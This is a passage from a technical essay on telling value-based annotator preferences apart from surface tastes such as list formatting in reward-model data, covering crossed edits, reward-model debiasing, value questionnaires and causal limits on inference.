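log-odds of choosing caution when it is the prose = c − f

In the first row, the log-odds are 0.754 for 68% and 0.575 for 64%. Half their sum is c = 0.66, and half their difference is f = 0.09. In the second row, the log-odds are 0.847 and −0.663, so c = 0.09 and f = 0.76.

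With 140 members in B, each effect has a standard error of about 0.03 if all choices are independent. The true standard error will be larger because people and questions differ, so the developer should resample both people and questions. The comparison between the groups is the important one, because a liking for lists that A and B share wouldn't explain the split.

B may also care about both caution and list formatting. If its members chose the cautious response 80% of the time when it was a list and 50% of the time when it was prose, both effects would be 0.69.

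The calculation assumes that the two effects add up. The developer can check this by including some pairs in which both answers are lists and some in which both are prose. If the effects do add up, B in the first row of the table should choose caution about 66% of the time in both kinds of pair. If B instead chose caution 75% of the time between lists but only 55% between prose answers, its preference for caution would depend on the format, perhaps because warnings are easier to notice in a list.

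### When the edit changes something else

Language models often change more than they are asked to. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated the problem with a feature that should not matter. They added typos to movie reviews that started with a vowel, then estimated how starting with a vowel affected a reward model's score. GPT-4o rewrote the reviews to start with a consonant, but it also fixed the typos, although its instructions were to change nothing else. One review received these scores:

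| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| Rewritten | no | no | −5.6 |
| Rewritten back | yes | no | −5.6 |

Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that starting with a vowel has no effect on the score. Comparing the original with the first rewrite wrongly suggests that it lowers the score by 2 points, because of the typos. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote each response twice to avoid this error. When Reber and colleagues increased the number of typos, the estimates from double rewriting stayed near zero, while those from single rewriting became increasingly wrong.

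Reber and colleagues also applied double rewriting to several leading reward models. Comparing the average scores of long and short responses gave much larger estimates of the effect of length than double rewriting did. They suggest that the apparent length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons.

The proof that double rewriting works assumes that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score doesn't depend on the feature being tested. The first assumption is reasonable for typos, which GPT-4o fixes in either direction. It is doubtful for length, because making an answer longer tends to add information while making it shorter tends to remove it, so these changes don't cancel out.

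To test for length, the developer could instead write three versions of an answer: a short one, one padded with repetition, and one with useful new details. If B's members like length itself, they should choose the padded version over the short one more often than A's members do. If they like information, they should differ from A's members in this way only when the detailed version is compared with the short one.

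Edited text can also look odd. One example in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* changes a sentence about exercise and blood pressure to refer to "hemodynamic homeostasis". People might reject this because it sounds absurd, even if they don't mind ordinary technical language. In the paper's example of a longer answer, "strengthens muscles" becomes "muscular fortification through resistance training", so the edit adds jargon as well as length. People's apparent dislike of longer answers may partly be a dislike of this style.

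The appendix also prints the wrong instruction for turning lists back into prose. It repeats the instruction for removing agreeable language, probably because of a copying mistake.

Edits that remove only formatting are easier to check. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini write responses in Markdown and then remove the formatting marks without changing the words. They confirmed automatically that no marks remained, and read 50 random pairs to confirm that the meaning had not changed. This procedure is worth copying, although finding no faults in 50 pairs is consistent with a fault rate of up to about 6%.

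Turning a list into natural prose requires more rewriting, so people should check those edits. The checkers should not belong to A or B or know the purpose of the test. For each pair, the developer can ask them:

- whether one version is more cautious
- whether one version contains information that the other lacks
- whether either version reads unnaturally

The developer can then repair or drop the pairs that fail. Small flaws matter less when comparing groups, because a strange phrase that A and B dislike equally won't create a difference between them. Mixing the edited pairs with ordinary ones also helps. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature makes it more noticeable, and annotators who see 20 versions of the same contrast may guess what is being tested.

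### Removing features inside the reward model

Instead of editing the responses, the developer can edit the reward model. A typical reward model turns a response into a long list of numbers, h, and calculates the score as a weighted sum of those numbers. If researchers average h over long responses and subtract the average over short ones, they get a direction that roughly represents length. Scaling this direction to length 1 gives p, and they can remove it from any response:

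h′ = h − (p · h) p

The score calculated from h′ no longer depends on that direction. A developer could remove the directions for length and lists from both B's reward model and a model for everyone, then check whether B's model still predicts B's held-out choices better. If it does, something besides the removed features probably distinguishes B.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested this kind of removal on five reward models, with mixed results:

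| Feature | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Length | an older model favored longer correct answers, while several newer ones penalized them | both biases shrank |
| Expressed uncertainty | accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with a statement of uncertainty | the penalty shrank |
| Position in a list of options | every model favored some positions | the bias shrank clearly in three models |
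| Agreement with the user | models sided with a wrong suggestion on 24–63% of questions they could otherwise answer correctly | wrong agreement fell only at the cost of correct agreement or other problems |

Removing the directions for length, uncertainty and position hardly changed the models' accuracy on a general test. The method failed for agreement with the user because the models' internal representation of agreement overlapped with useful signals. Fein and colleagues also found that the reward models responded to the writing styles of particular language models. They argue that removing a single direction can't fix this, because style is too entangled with content.

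Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, report more success with sycophancy by removing several directions at once, which improved results on sycophantic answers for all eight reward models they tested. However, the sycophantic answer was always the worse one in their test, so they could not measure whether the method preserves agreement when the user is right, the case where removal failed for Fein and colleagues.

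The *HARVE* results also show how hard it is to isolate style. Liu, Bo and colleagues estimated a style direction by comparing long and short answers, but its correlation with differences in length was only 0.20. It also captured qualities such as polish and confidence. On the kinds of error they were trying to fix, removing this direction alone lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on average, while removing the full set raised it by 16.7.

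This matters for B because a direction meant to represent length could also carry information about caution. The developer should also leave the uncertainty direction in place. Fein and colleagues treat the models' reaction to uncertainty as a bias, but for B, hedging may express caution.

The same edit may not suit both groups' models. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) learned directions from controlled rewrites, with a separate term for changes that all the rewrites shared, and found that the most useful edits varied between reward models and datasets. Some methods also don't cover lists. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adjusts neurons linked to five surface features but leaves lists to future work. Sun and colleagues, however, suppress features linked to Markdown formatting, which raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points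 on a test where style and quality conflict.

Correcting for one feature can also make another more important. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that such corrections can shift training pressure onto other features, so a chatbot no longer rewarded for long answers might learn to use more lists instead. After editing B's reward model, the developer should therefore test it again on counterfactual pairs for every feature, including those they did not try to change.

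If the edited model no longer predicts B's choices well, B's members may have cared mainly about lists, or the model may have represented caution along the direction that the developer removed. The members' own choices in the crossed design can distinguish these explanations, because those choices don't depend on how the reward model represents lists or caution.

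## Comparing the groups with annotator attributes and value questionnaires

Suppose the crossed design shows that B's members prefer the cautious answer whether it is a list or prose. The developer still doesn't know why. Some may think a chatbot should never risk harming its users, while others may have a chronic illness and find the warnings useful. To learn more, the developer needs evidence beyond their choices, such as the annotators' age, country, education and politics, or their answers to questionnaires about values.

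### What an association with an attribute can show

The grouping algorithm doesn't use these attributes. If B's members are older or more religious than A's, the split probably reflects something about the people rather than noise, as long as both kinds of people saw comparable pairs.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* for 388 train travelers in Switzerland, who had each chosen between two routes nine times. They assumed that people cared about time, cost and comfort, then used a variant of the EM algorithm from *MaxMin-RLHF* to sort the travelers into three groups. About 262 people gave most weight to comfort, 88 to time and 38 to cost.

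Business travelers made up 23% of the time group but 9% of the whole sample. People on shopping trips made up 16% of the cost group, compared with 8% overall. The average income was about $84,000 in the time group, compared with $69,000 in the cost group.

These differences make it more believable that the groups are real, but they also suggest an explanation that has little to do with values. Employers often pay for business trips, and arriving late for a meeting has worse consequences than arriving late at a shop. The same person could therefore belong to the time group when travelling for work and the cost group when going shopping.

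A group's association with age or education doesn't rule out a preference for surface features either, since the preference for prose over lists also varies with both. The developer still needs the edited pairs to tell whether the older members of B prefer more caution or more bullet points.

Finding no association is just as inconclusive, because people of the same age, country and party can disagree about what matters. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites evidence that moral values influence judgments of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background does. For less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar, demographic attributes often fail to explain disagreement. Xu and Jurgens also warn against the ecological fallacy, which is inferring what an individual thinks from the average of a group.

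### Testing for an association

Suppose that 84 of B's 140 members (60%) are over 50, compared with 104 of A's 260 members (40%). The developer can test this difference in four steps:

1. **Measure the association.** The difference here is 20 percentage points. For attributes with several categories, such as country, Cramér's V measures the strength of an association from 0 to 1. Here it is 0.19.
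2. **Shuffle the labels.** In a permutation test, the developer randomly deals out the 260 A labels and 140 B labels among the annotators, recalculates the difference, and repeats this thousands of times. The shuffled differences have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so fewer than one shuffle in 1,000 will reach 20.
3. **Correct for the number of attributes.** A Bonferroni correction is too strict when attributes overlap, as age and income do. Instead, the developer can shuffle the labels once for all the attributes together and record the strongest association each time. A real association should beat 95% of these maximums.
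4. **Predict new annotators.** The developer fits a model that predicts group membership from attributes, using some of the annotators, and tests it on the others.

The last step shows that an association may be of little help in predicting an individual's group. In the example, someone over 50 has a 45% chance of belonging to B, and someone younger has a 26% chance. Both figures are below 50%, so the best guess for everyone is still A. Knowing people's ages therefore leaves accuracy at 65%, although log loss falls from 0.647 to 0.629.

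Results from small groups need particularly careful interpretation. Among the train travelers, the cost group has about six shoppers where we would expect three, and chance alone would produce at least that many about 8% of the time. The time group has about 20 business travelers where we would expect eight, which is far more convincing.

If annotators joined in several waves, the developer should shuffle labels only within each wave. Otherwise, a difference between waves could be mistaken for a difference between age groups. This doesn't work when everyone in a wave is in the same age group, because shuffling labels within that wave changes nothing.

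### How assignment errors hide associations

Any algorithm puts some annotators in the wrong group, which makes the groups look more alike than they are. Suppose that two groups are the same size, and that 65% of one and 35% of the other are religious. If the algorithm misplaces 20% of each group, the percentages it returns will be

0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 35% = 59%

0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 65% = 41%

The true difference of 30 points appears as 18. For two groups of equal size with the same error rate,

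observed difference = true difference × (1 − 2 × assignment error)

Statisticians who work with latent classes correct for this in three steps. They first infer the groups from the choices alone. They then assign each person to a group and estimate how often members of each true group end up in each assigned group. Finally, they estimate the association between group and attribute while holding those error rates fixed.

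In 2004, Bolck, Croon and Hagenaars proposed a version that reweights people. In the example, each person the algorithm put in the more religious group counts as 1.33 people toward that group's percentage, and each person it put in the other group counts as −0.33. The corrected figure is 1.33 × 59% − 0.33 × 41% = 65%, which is the true percentage.

The correction increases the estimated difference and its standard error by the same factor, so it doesn't strengthen the evidence. An association that wasn't significant before the correction won't be significant afterward.

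The correction also depends on an accurate estimate of the error rate. The usual estimate comes from the model's own probabilities, which are often overconfident. Comparing prompt halves gives a safer estimate of about 11%, if the groups are distinct and the errors are independent. At that error rate, the observed 20-point age difference between A and B would correspond to a true difference of about 28 points. That figure is probably too high, because the final groups use twice as many choices and should contain fewer errors.

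By the same calculation, a null result proves little. With a standard error of 5 points, an observed difference of zero is compatible with a true difference of up to about 10 points in either direction, or 14 after the correction.

These methods assume that errors are equally common whatever a person's age or religion. If older annotators made fewer choices, the algorithm would misplace more of them, and the correction would be wrong. Giving the algorithm everyone's age while it forms the groups would make a later comparison of their ages uninformative, because age would have helped create the groups.

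If annotators vary along a continuous range, there are no true groups to recover, and the developer should instead correlate age with each annotator's slope for caution. Noise weakens this correlation too. If only 42% of the variation in the estimated slopes is real, as in the earlier example of a weakly divisive feature, a true correlation of 0.30 will appear as 0.19.

### Expert and lay readers who read different stories

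In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) found groups that seem to match an attribute closely. They combined five datasets in which 101 people had rated short stories by humans and language models. They measured 17 properties of each story, such as sentence length, the variety of its themes and how much its mood changed. For each reader, they trained a model to predict which of two stories that person had rated higher, and measured how much each property contributed to the predictions. They sorted the readers into two clusters by these contributions.

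The clustering algorithm had no information about anyone's expertise, but one cluster consisted mainly of lay readers and the other mainly of literary experts. The lay readers' ratings depended more on sentence structure, vocabulary and readability, while the experts' ratings depended more on themes, rhetorical devices and mood.

However, the experts and lay readers had not read the same stories:

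| Dataset | Readers | Texts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLM | 68 business students | 122 film synopses of about 80 words | seven-point scales |
| HANNA | 10 crowdworkers | 1,056 short stories | five-point scales |
| CONFEDERACY | 10 writing students | 65 stories from one comic prompt | ten-point scales |
| TTCW | 7 critics and writers | 48 stories, 12 of them from *The New Yorker* | 14 yes-or-no questions |
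| PRONVSPROMPT | 6 critics | 180 film synopses of about 600 words | seven-point scales |

Each dataset had its own texts, its own rating scale and one type of reader, so the clusters could reflect expertise, the texts or the scales. A permutation test within each dataset can't separate the effect of expertise from the other two, because no dataset contains both experts and lay readers.

The stories could easily have produced the clusters. In PRONVSPROMPT, critics compared synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron with synopses by GPT-4, and preferred GPT-4's only 13% of the time. GPT-4's synopses were much more cheerful, with an average sentiment of 0.78 compared with 0.05 for Pron's. Any feature that distinguishes Pron's texts from GPT-4's, including mood, helps predict these ratings, even if the critics didn't care about it. The business students might have produced the same pattern if they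 had read the same texts.

The clusters also don't capture the direction of a preference. A property's contribution measures how much it helps predict a reader's ratings, but not whether the reader likes it, so someone who loves long sentences and someone who hates them could end up in the same cluster. The researchers inferred the direction afterward from the properties of the texts each cluster tended to prefer.

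Marco and colleagues argue that finding the same pattern across such varied datasets makes it more credible. Critics from two datasets landed mostly in the same cluster, which gives this argument some support. But both of those datasets compared writing by professional authors with writing by chatbots, while the lay readers saw more ordinary human writing. The writing students all judged stories from one prompt but still fell into both clusters. This split might reflect differences in taste, or it might be noise, since each student rated only 13 stories.

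Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish causes and that their definition of an expert depends on the dataset. The comparison would have been much more informative if critics and business students had rated the same stories.

### What value questionnaires measure

Age and education are at best rough proxies for values. A questionnaire asks about values more directly, and without showing anyone a chatbot's answers. The developer could choose among several established ones:

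| Questionnaire | What it measures | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Portrait Values Questionnaire | ten basic values, such as security, achievement and hedonism | read 40 short descriptions of people and rate how similar they are to each |
| Short Schwartz Value Survey | the same ten values, with one item each | rate how important each value is as a guide in life |
| World Values Survey | traditional versus secular values, and survival versus self-expression | answer questions about religion, authority, trust, tolerance and similar topics |
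| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | concern for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity | rate how relevant certain considerations are to moral judgments, and how far they agree with moral statements |

The Portrait Values Questionnaire uses a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the questionnaire's ten values form four broader dimensions: openness to change, self-transcendence (concern for the welfare of others), self-enhancement, and conservation (which includes security, conformity and tradition). The two World Values Survey dimensions come largely from comparisons of national averages, so they may separate countries better than they separate people within a country.

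People answer questionnaires carelessly too. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) gave participants a long intake survey before a five-day study of personalized chatbots, and excluded 82 people who skipped an exceptional number of questions or gave nearly the same answer throughout. If they aren't excluded, careless people could create a false association between groups and values. If many people in B clicked through both tasks and agreed with every statement, B would score high on security and on everything else. Subtracting each person's average rating helps, because the score then shows which values the person ranks above others.

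A survey like the one by Akbulut and colleagues would cost about $3,500 for 400 annotators, based on their median completion time of 26 minutes and rate of $20 an hour. Their survey also covered hobbies, life events and personal circumstances, so a questionnaire about values alone would cost less.

### Predicting which scale should separate the groups

The Schwartz values, the moral foundations and the World Values Survey dimensions provide 17 scales, so A and B may well differ on one of them by chance. We could also easily explain almost any result afterward. If B scored high on benevolence, we could say that its members want to protect others. If it scored high on conformity, we could say that they respect medical authority.

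The developer should therefore write down the expected result before looking at the scores. The obvious prediction is that group B will score higher on security. People who value self-direction might prefer the permissive answer, because it leaves the decision to them. Achievement should have little effect on which answer people prefer, so if B also scores higher on achievement, the scores may reflect a general habit of agreeing with questionnaire items.

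A prediction should also cover how the relationship between values and choices varies across prompts. People who value security should choose cautious responses more often when the stakes are high, as in questions about medicine or money. The relationship should be weaker for recipes, where a warning prevents little harm.

The crossed design allows a stricter test of this prediction. If a value difference produced the split, security should correlate with each annotator's content effect but not with the format effect. If security correlated only with the format effect, the developer would have found an unexpected link between security and a preference for lists, but no evidence of B's concern for safety.

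With 40 crossed comparisons per person, a typical content effect has a standard error of about 0.32. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.4, a true correlation of 0.25 with security would appear as about 0.19. The standard error of a correlation among 400 people is about 0.05, so the study could detect that correlation, but probably not a true correlation of 0.10.

### Whether the questions mean the same to everyone

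A higher security score in group B shows that its members value security more than group A's members do only if both groups understand the questions in the same way. This condition is called measurement invariance. For example, someone in a city with high crime may read "living in secure surroundings" as a question about burglary, while someone elsewhere may think of health insurance.

Psychologists usually describe an answer to one item with the equation

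answer = intercept + loading × value + error

The loading measures how strongly the item reflects the value, and the intercept is the answer we would expect from someone with an average level of it. The standard test fits this model to the groups together and adds restrictions one at a time:

1. **Same structure.** The same items must reflect the same value in both groups.
2. **Same loadings.** If the loadings are also equal, the developer can compare how strongly security relates to other things, such as choosing caution.
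3. **Same intercepts.** If the intercepts are equal too, the developer can compare the groups' average scores.

At each step, the researcher checks whether the restriction makes the model fit noticeably worse. If only one or two items cause the worse fit, they can let those items differ and keep the rest equal.

Unequal intercepts can make the average scores of A and B differ even when their values don't. Suppose people in one country answer the security items half a point higher than people elsewhere with the same values, perhaps because of the translation. If 70% of B and 40% of A come from that country, B's average will be 0.15 points higher even if security matters equally to everyone. The developer should therefore test invariance between countries and languages as well as between A and B.

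The Short Schwartz Value Survey makes this difficult because it has only one item for security. If that item behaves differently in two countries, no other security item would reveal it. The 40-item questionnaire is the better choice here because it has several items for each value, although B's 140 members are few for this kind of test.

The preference task can fail in the same way. A's members may take "better" to mean more useful to themselves, while B's members take it to mean safer for the public. One simple check is to show both groups some of the crossed pairs and ask which answer is more cautious. If the groups agree about that but choose differently, they read the answers alike but want different things. If they disagree about which answer is more cautious, their choices may differ because they read the text differently.

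### How well questionnaires predict judgments about AI

There is little direct evidence that questionnaire scores predict choices between AI responses. PluriHarms comes close to providing it, but its 100 participants rated how harmful prompts were instead of comparing responses. They also completed the Short Schwartz Value Survey, a 20-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and scales for empathy, imagination and familiarity with AI. Everyone rated the same 150 prompts, so differences in which prompts people saw can't explain the results.

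Li and colleagues reduced the 21 psychological measures to three factors. One contrasts power and authority with concern for others, another combines moral concern with empathy and openness, and the last contrasts tradition with the pursuit of pleasure and stimulation. Together with demographic attributes, these factors explained 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings. Adding interactions between traits raised this to 6.9%, while features of the prompts explained 27%.

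Among the personal traits, experience of online toxicity and frequent use of social media were the strongest predictors of higher harm ratings. Participants who were male, liberal or more educated tended to give lower ratings. The psychological factors also had small effects on how people responded to particular kinds of prompt. For example, people who leaned toward power and authority reacted more strongly to sexual content and less strongly to harm to children.

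Li and colleagues argue that 2.3% is meaningful because most of the variation comes from the prompts, which limits how much personal traits could explain. That is a fair point, but 2.3% may also be close to what chance would produce. The study tested 13 traits on 100 people, and 13 random numbers per person would explain about 13% of the variance in those people's average ratings. If differences between people's averages make up a sixth of all the variance, the random numbers would explain about 2% of the total.

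The paper's significance tests don't settle this. The model for traits allowed for differences between prompts but not for differences between annotators that the traits don't explain, so it treated one person's 150 ratings almost as if they came from 150 people. Shuffling the traits between annotators while keeping each person's ratings together would give a more reliable answer. Each of the three factors also combines several values, so the analysis couldn't show whether a single value, such as security, predicts harm ratings.

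The most direct test uses PRISM, whose participants stated which qualities they wanted in a chatbot before comparing any responses. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict which of two responses each participant preferred. Its held-out log loss was 0.684 without any information about the person and 0.680 with their stated preferences, a difference well within the margin of error.

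Two other columns in the survey data appear to record only the order in which the options were listed, yet they reduced the loss by 0.013 and 0.011, more than the stated preferences did. If the columns do record only that order, gains of this size are noise. The result is therefore null, but 8,000 comparisons are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

### Value profiles written from people's ratings

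Sorensen and colleagues mainly studied a different approach, in which a language model infers people's values from their ratings. An encoder, usually Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads some of a person's ratings and lists values or beliefs the person may hold. A decoder, the smaller model Gemma 2, uses this list, called a value profile, to predict the person's other ratings. The researchers trained the decoder on half of the people and tested it on the rest, repeating this with five random splits.

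They measured how much each kind of information reduced the decoder's held-out log loss, compared with knowing nothing about the person:

| Dataset | What people judged | Raters | Earlier ratings | Value profile | Two clusters | All demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | US political and social questions | 10,000 | 0.158 | 0.117 | 0.088 | 0.128 |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | hate speech | 864 | 0.079 | 0.060 | −0.004 | 0.003 |
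| DICES | toxicity of chatbot conversations | 160 | 0.105 | 0.074 | 0.064 | 0.002 |
| ValuePrism | morality of actions | 4,500 | 0.305 | 0.286 | −0.001 | – |
| Habermas-Likert | UK political questions | 259 | 0.042 | 0.022 | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| PRISM | chatbot responses | 1,400 | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

On the four large datasets, the profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in the earlier ratings. ValuePrism is a special case because its "raters" are individual values, rights and duties rather than people. The researchers put little weight on Habermas-Likert and PRISM, which have fewer than 10,000 ratings each. In PRISM, the profiles seem to contain twice as much information as the ratings the encoder wrote them from, which makes no sense as a measure of information and shows how noisy the figures are.

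Sorensen and colleagues also used the profiles to sort people into groups. They took 100 profiles at random and calculated how well the decoder predicted each person's ratings with each profile. To form two clusters, they searched for the pair of profiles that gave the best predictions when each person was assigned whichever of the two predicted their ratings better. The method doesn't require people to have rated the same items, and each cluster comes with a written description.

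Two clusters kept 60% of the useful information in DICES. In OpinionQA, they kept 51% according to the main text but 56% according to the detailed results, and the 56% matches the figures in the table. For hate speech, two clusters were slightly worse than no information but four kept 37%, so a developer who tried only K = 2 would have missed these groups.

The comparison with demographics differed greatly between the two datasets where clustering worked best. In OpinionQA, one cluster consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and the other mostly of liberals. Political ideology alone reduced the loss by 0.091, about as much as the two clusters did. This supports the idea that the clusters reflect political values, although the questions were largely political.

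In DICES, the two clusters raised accuracy from 71.8% to 75.6%, while demographics added almost nothing. In the four-cluster version, age, gender, race, education and country were spread almost evenly across the clusters. All the raters had judged the same conversations, so differences in what they saw don't explain the clusters. This is good evidence that a group can predict people's judgments without matching any demographic attribute. A developer who dismissed B because its members had nothing demographic in common could be making a serious mistake.

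It's less surprising that clusters often predict better than demographics do, because the algorithm assigns each person to a cluster using their earlier ratings of similar items, while demographic attributes contain no ratings.

### When a profile gives a taste the name of a value

The encoder is instructed to describe "values or beliefs" and is allowed to speculate, so it will probably describe a person in terms of values whatever the reason for their ratings. Suppose it reads 40 choices by a member of B who likes long lists. The chosen answers often contain warnings, so it might write that this person values safety and thoroughness. The decoder would then predict that the person will choose long, cautious answers. It would often be right, because length and caution also go together in the held-out pairs, so good predictions can't show that the profile gives the right reason for the choices.

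Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several values could fit the same ratings and that the encoder may select among them arbitrarily. In their PRISM clusters, for example, one description includes appreciating simplicity, and another includes appreciating nuanced and comprehensive answers. These could be values, but they could equally be preferences for short and long answers.

The DICES descriptions raise a similar doubt. They describe raters in one cluster as highly tolerant of offensive language and raters in the other as reacting strongly to hostility. But they describe both groups as caring more about intention than impact, so that trait can't be what separates them. The clusters may differ mainly in how readily raters call something toxic. Xu and Jurgens note that lenient rating is associated with personality traits such as agreeableness, so even this difference may not reflect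 a disagreement about what is acceptable.

The main text says that the OpinionQA descriptions often mention politics. These descriptions are harder to check because the appendix has the toxicity descriptions from DICES in their place, probably by mistake.

Sorensen and colleagues tested whether the profiles are interpretable. They gave Gemini two profiles and two sets of predictions and asked it to match them. It was right 80–96% of the time, depending on the dataset. This shows that the decoder responds sensibly to the words in a profile, but not that the profile describes the person.

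A developer who wants to use profiles for group B could try several stronger tests:

- **Simulated raters.** Create annotators who choose only by length and see what the encoder writes about them. If it says that they value safety, it will probably say the same about real people who like long answers.
- **Style profiles.** Ask the encoder to describe each person's tastes in length, format and tone without mentioning values. If these profiles predict held-out choices equally well, the choices give no reason to prefer the value profiles.
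- **Crossed pairs.** Use the profiles to predict choices between a cautious answer in prose and a permissive one in a list. A profile that mistakes a taste for a value should now predict badly.
- **Independent questionnaires.** Check whether people whose profiles mention safety also score higher on security.

The developer could also show each person their own profile alongside someone else's and ask which fits better. Asking only whether their own profile is accurate would be a weaker test, because Wu's choice blindness experiment suggests that many people would accept and even defend a false one.

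### Mistaking irrelevance for opposition

Human researchers can also mislabel a preference, such as the 34-point drop in Community Alignment for responses that mentioned sustainability. They could easily apply a label like "opposed to environmentalism" to a group of annotators who showed this pattern strongly.

Movva and colleagues note that the topic was mostly irrelevant to the prompts and that about 75% of the annotators identify as center or left-leaning.

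The prompts are stronger evidence than the annotators' politics. The 75% includes people in the center, and political labels don't measure concern for the environment. "Left" and "right" may also mean different things in Brazil, India and France, which is again a problem of measurement invariance.

Politics may still play some part. Irrelevance could explain why most annotators reject these answers, while values explain why some reject them more than others. Movva and colleagues tested whether preferences differed between demographic groups by comparing a regression with a single slope for everyone to one with a separate slope for each group. The preference against sustainability varied significantly with both politics and country after a Bonferroni correction. However, the test treats each choice as independent, although most annotators made dozens, so the evidence is weaker than the very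 small p-values suggest.

Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on these data might penalize sustainability even when someone asks about it. To find out what a group of such annotators objects to, the developer could collect new response pairs for prompts that ask how to reduce a trip's environmental impact and for prompts that just ask for a cheap hotel. Annotators who object to irrelevant advice should reject the eco-friendly answer only for the hotel prompts, while those who oppose environmentalism should tend to reject it for both.

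## Interpreting and using a group when both explanations fit

The most divisive preference in Community Alignment, for prose or lists, also varies with annotators' demographics. Movva and colleagues used likelihood-ratio tests to link the preference against sustainability to politics and country. The same tests link the preference for prose or lists to education (p = 1.1 × 10⁻⁸), age (1.8 × 10⁻⁷) and gender (5.1 × 10⁻⁶). These three results remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, but the results for country and politics do not.

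If an algorithm found a "prose group" in these data, its members would therefore share a taste in formatting and probably also differ from everyone else in age and education.

As with sustainability, the p-values overstate the evidence, and in such a large dataset even a trivial difference can be highly significant. Each regression also includes only one feature besides length. Education groups also differed over concrete suggestions versus social critique (p = 2.6 × 10⁻⁶), so if list answers tend to contain more concrete suggestions, part of the difference over lists may be about content. Recruitment is another possible cause, because nearly all of the least educated annotators in the English data joined in the second wave.

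### Four causal structures that look alike

Suppose the members of group B choose more warnings, more refusals and more lists than A's members do, and are also older. At least four causal structures could produce this pattern:

| Structure | What it would mean for B | What else we should see |
|---|---|---|
| The value acts through the feature | members want caution, and choose refusals because refusing is cautious | they also choose other forms of caution |
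| Background causes both | older people want more caution and, for separate reasons, like lists | among people of the same age, liking lists no longer predicts wanting caution |
| The feature stands in for quality | list answers in these data happen to be more complete | the taste for lists disappears when both formats have the same content |
| The group mixes two kinds of people | some members want caution and others want lists | few members show both preferences |

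The first structure is hard to test with the crossed design, because nobody can write a refusal that involves no caution. The developer can instead add a third kind of answer that helps but sets limits, such as a maximum dose and a symptom that warrants seeing a doctor. People who value caution should like this answer about as much as a refusal, or more, while people who simply like refusals should still pick the refusal.

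The developer can test for a common background by estimating each annotator's content and format effects from the crossed pairs, then correlating the two effects across all annotators and again within age bands. This works only for recorded causes. If the real cause is an annotator's profession and the survey didn't cover it, the correlation will remain.

A mixture of two kinds of people is easier to detect. Suppose 70 of B's members have a content effect of 0.8 and no format effect, while the other 70 have the reverse. Both of B's averages are then 0.4, as they would be if all 140 members had a moderate preference for both. But in the mixed group, people with a high content effect have a low format effect. With 40 crossed comparisons per person, the correlation between the two estimates would be about −0.6, compared with roughly zero if everyone were alike.

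Choices between a dataset's existing responses can't separate the first two structures. In both, the people who want caution also choose the feature, and their choices don't show why. The choices also can't separate a taste for lists from a taste for some unmeasured quality that list answers tend to have. Separating the two structures requires information about the annotators, while separating the two tastes requires new response pairs.

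The distinction affects what happens when a developer corrects for the feature. If people's background causes both a preference for lists and a wish for caution, the developer can remove the effect of lists and leave the wish for caution intact. But when a value leads people to prefer refusals, removing the effect of refusals also removes part of that value.

### An impossibility result

A more powerful model doesn't solve the problem. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for models that learn to predict a label from features. The data come from several environments, such as different hospitals or years, and are pooled with no record of which environment each example came from. An invariant feature directly causes the label, so its relationship with the label stays the same in every environment, while a spurious feature's relationship with the label can change.

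Their example has two environments of equal size and two yes-or-no features. The table shows how often each feature matches the label under two different causal stories:

| | Feature 1, in each environment | Feature 2, in each environment |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 is the cause | 75% and 75% | 80% and 90% |
| Feature 2 is the cause | 80% and 70% | 85% and 85% |
| Pooled data, under either story | 75% | 85% |

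The pooled data have the same distribution under both explanations, so no algorithm can use them to tell which feature is the cause, however many examples it is given. If the environments are labeled, the cause is obvious because only one feature has a constant match rate across them. By the general theorem, any pooled data of this kind could also have come from another causal process with different invariant features.

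Lin and colleagues also demonstrated this with colored images of handwritten digits. The digit's shape determined the label in one version, and its color did in the other. A method that inferred the environments reached 67% accuracy on new data in the first version and 18% in the second, because its design favored shape. A method that was given the true environments reached 66% and 85%.

Only part of this carries over to preference data. In the example, the spurious feature is an effect of the label, but an annotator's choice can't cause a response to contain a list, because the response already exists when the annotator reads it. This rules out one of the two causal stories, although an unmeasured quality could still make lists look like a cause of the choice. The theorem also assumes that the researcher has only features and labels, whereas a developer may also know who made each choice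 and be able to edit the responses. Even so, fitting a better model to the same choices won't make it possible to divide the shared part of the predictive gain.

The paper also works out what extra information would help. It has to meet two conditions:

- Once we know the invariant features, the extra information must not improve the prediction of the label.
- For every spurious feature, some way of splitting the data by the extra information must change that feature's relationship with the label.

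The inferred groups themselves break the first condition when used as the environments. Lin and colleagues prove that environments built from the features and labels break it, and an algorithm builds A and B from exactly those. Age can break it too. If older people want more caution, knowing someone's age helps predict their choice even when we know how cautious each response is.

A more basic reason not to treat annotators as environments is that these methods keep only the features that affect everyone's choices in the same way. A value difference means that a feature affects people's choices differently, so they would discard caution as spurious because A and B disagree about it.

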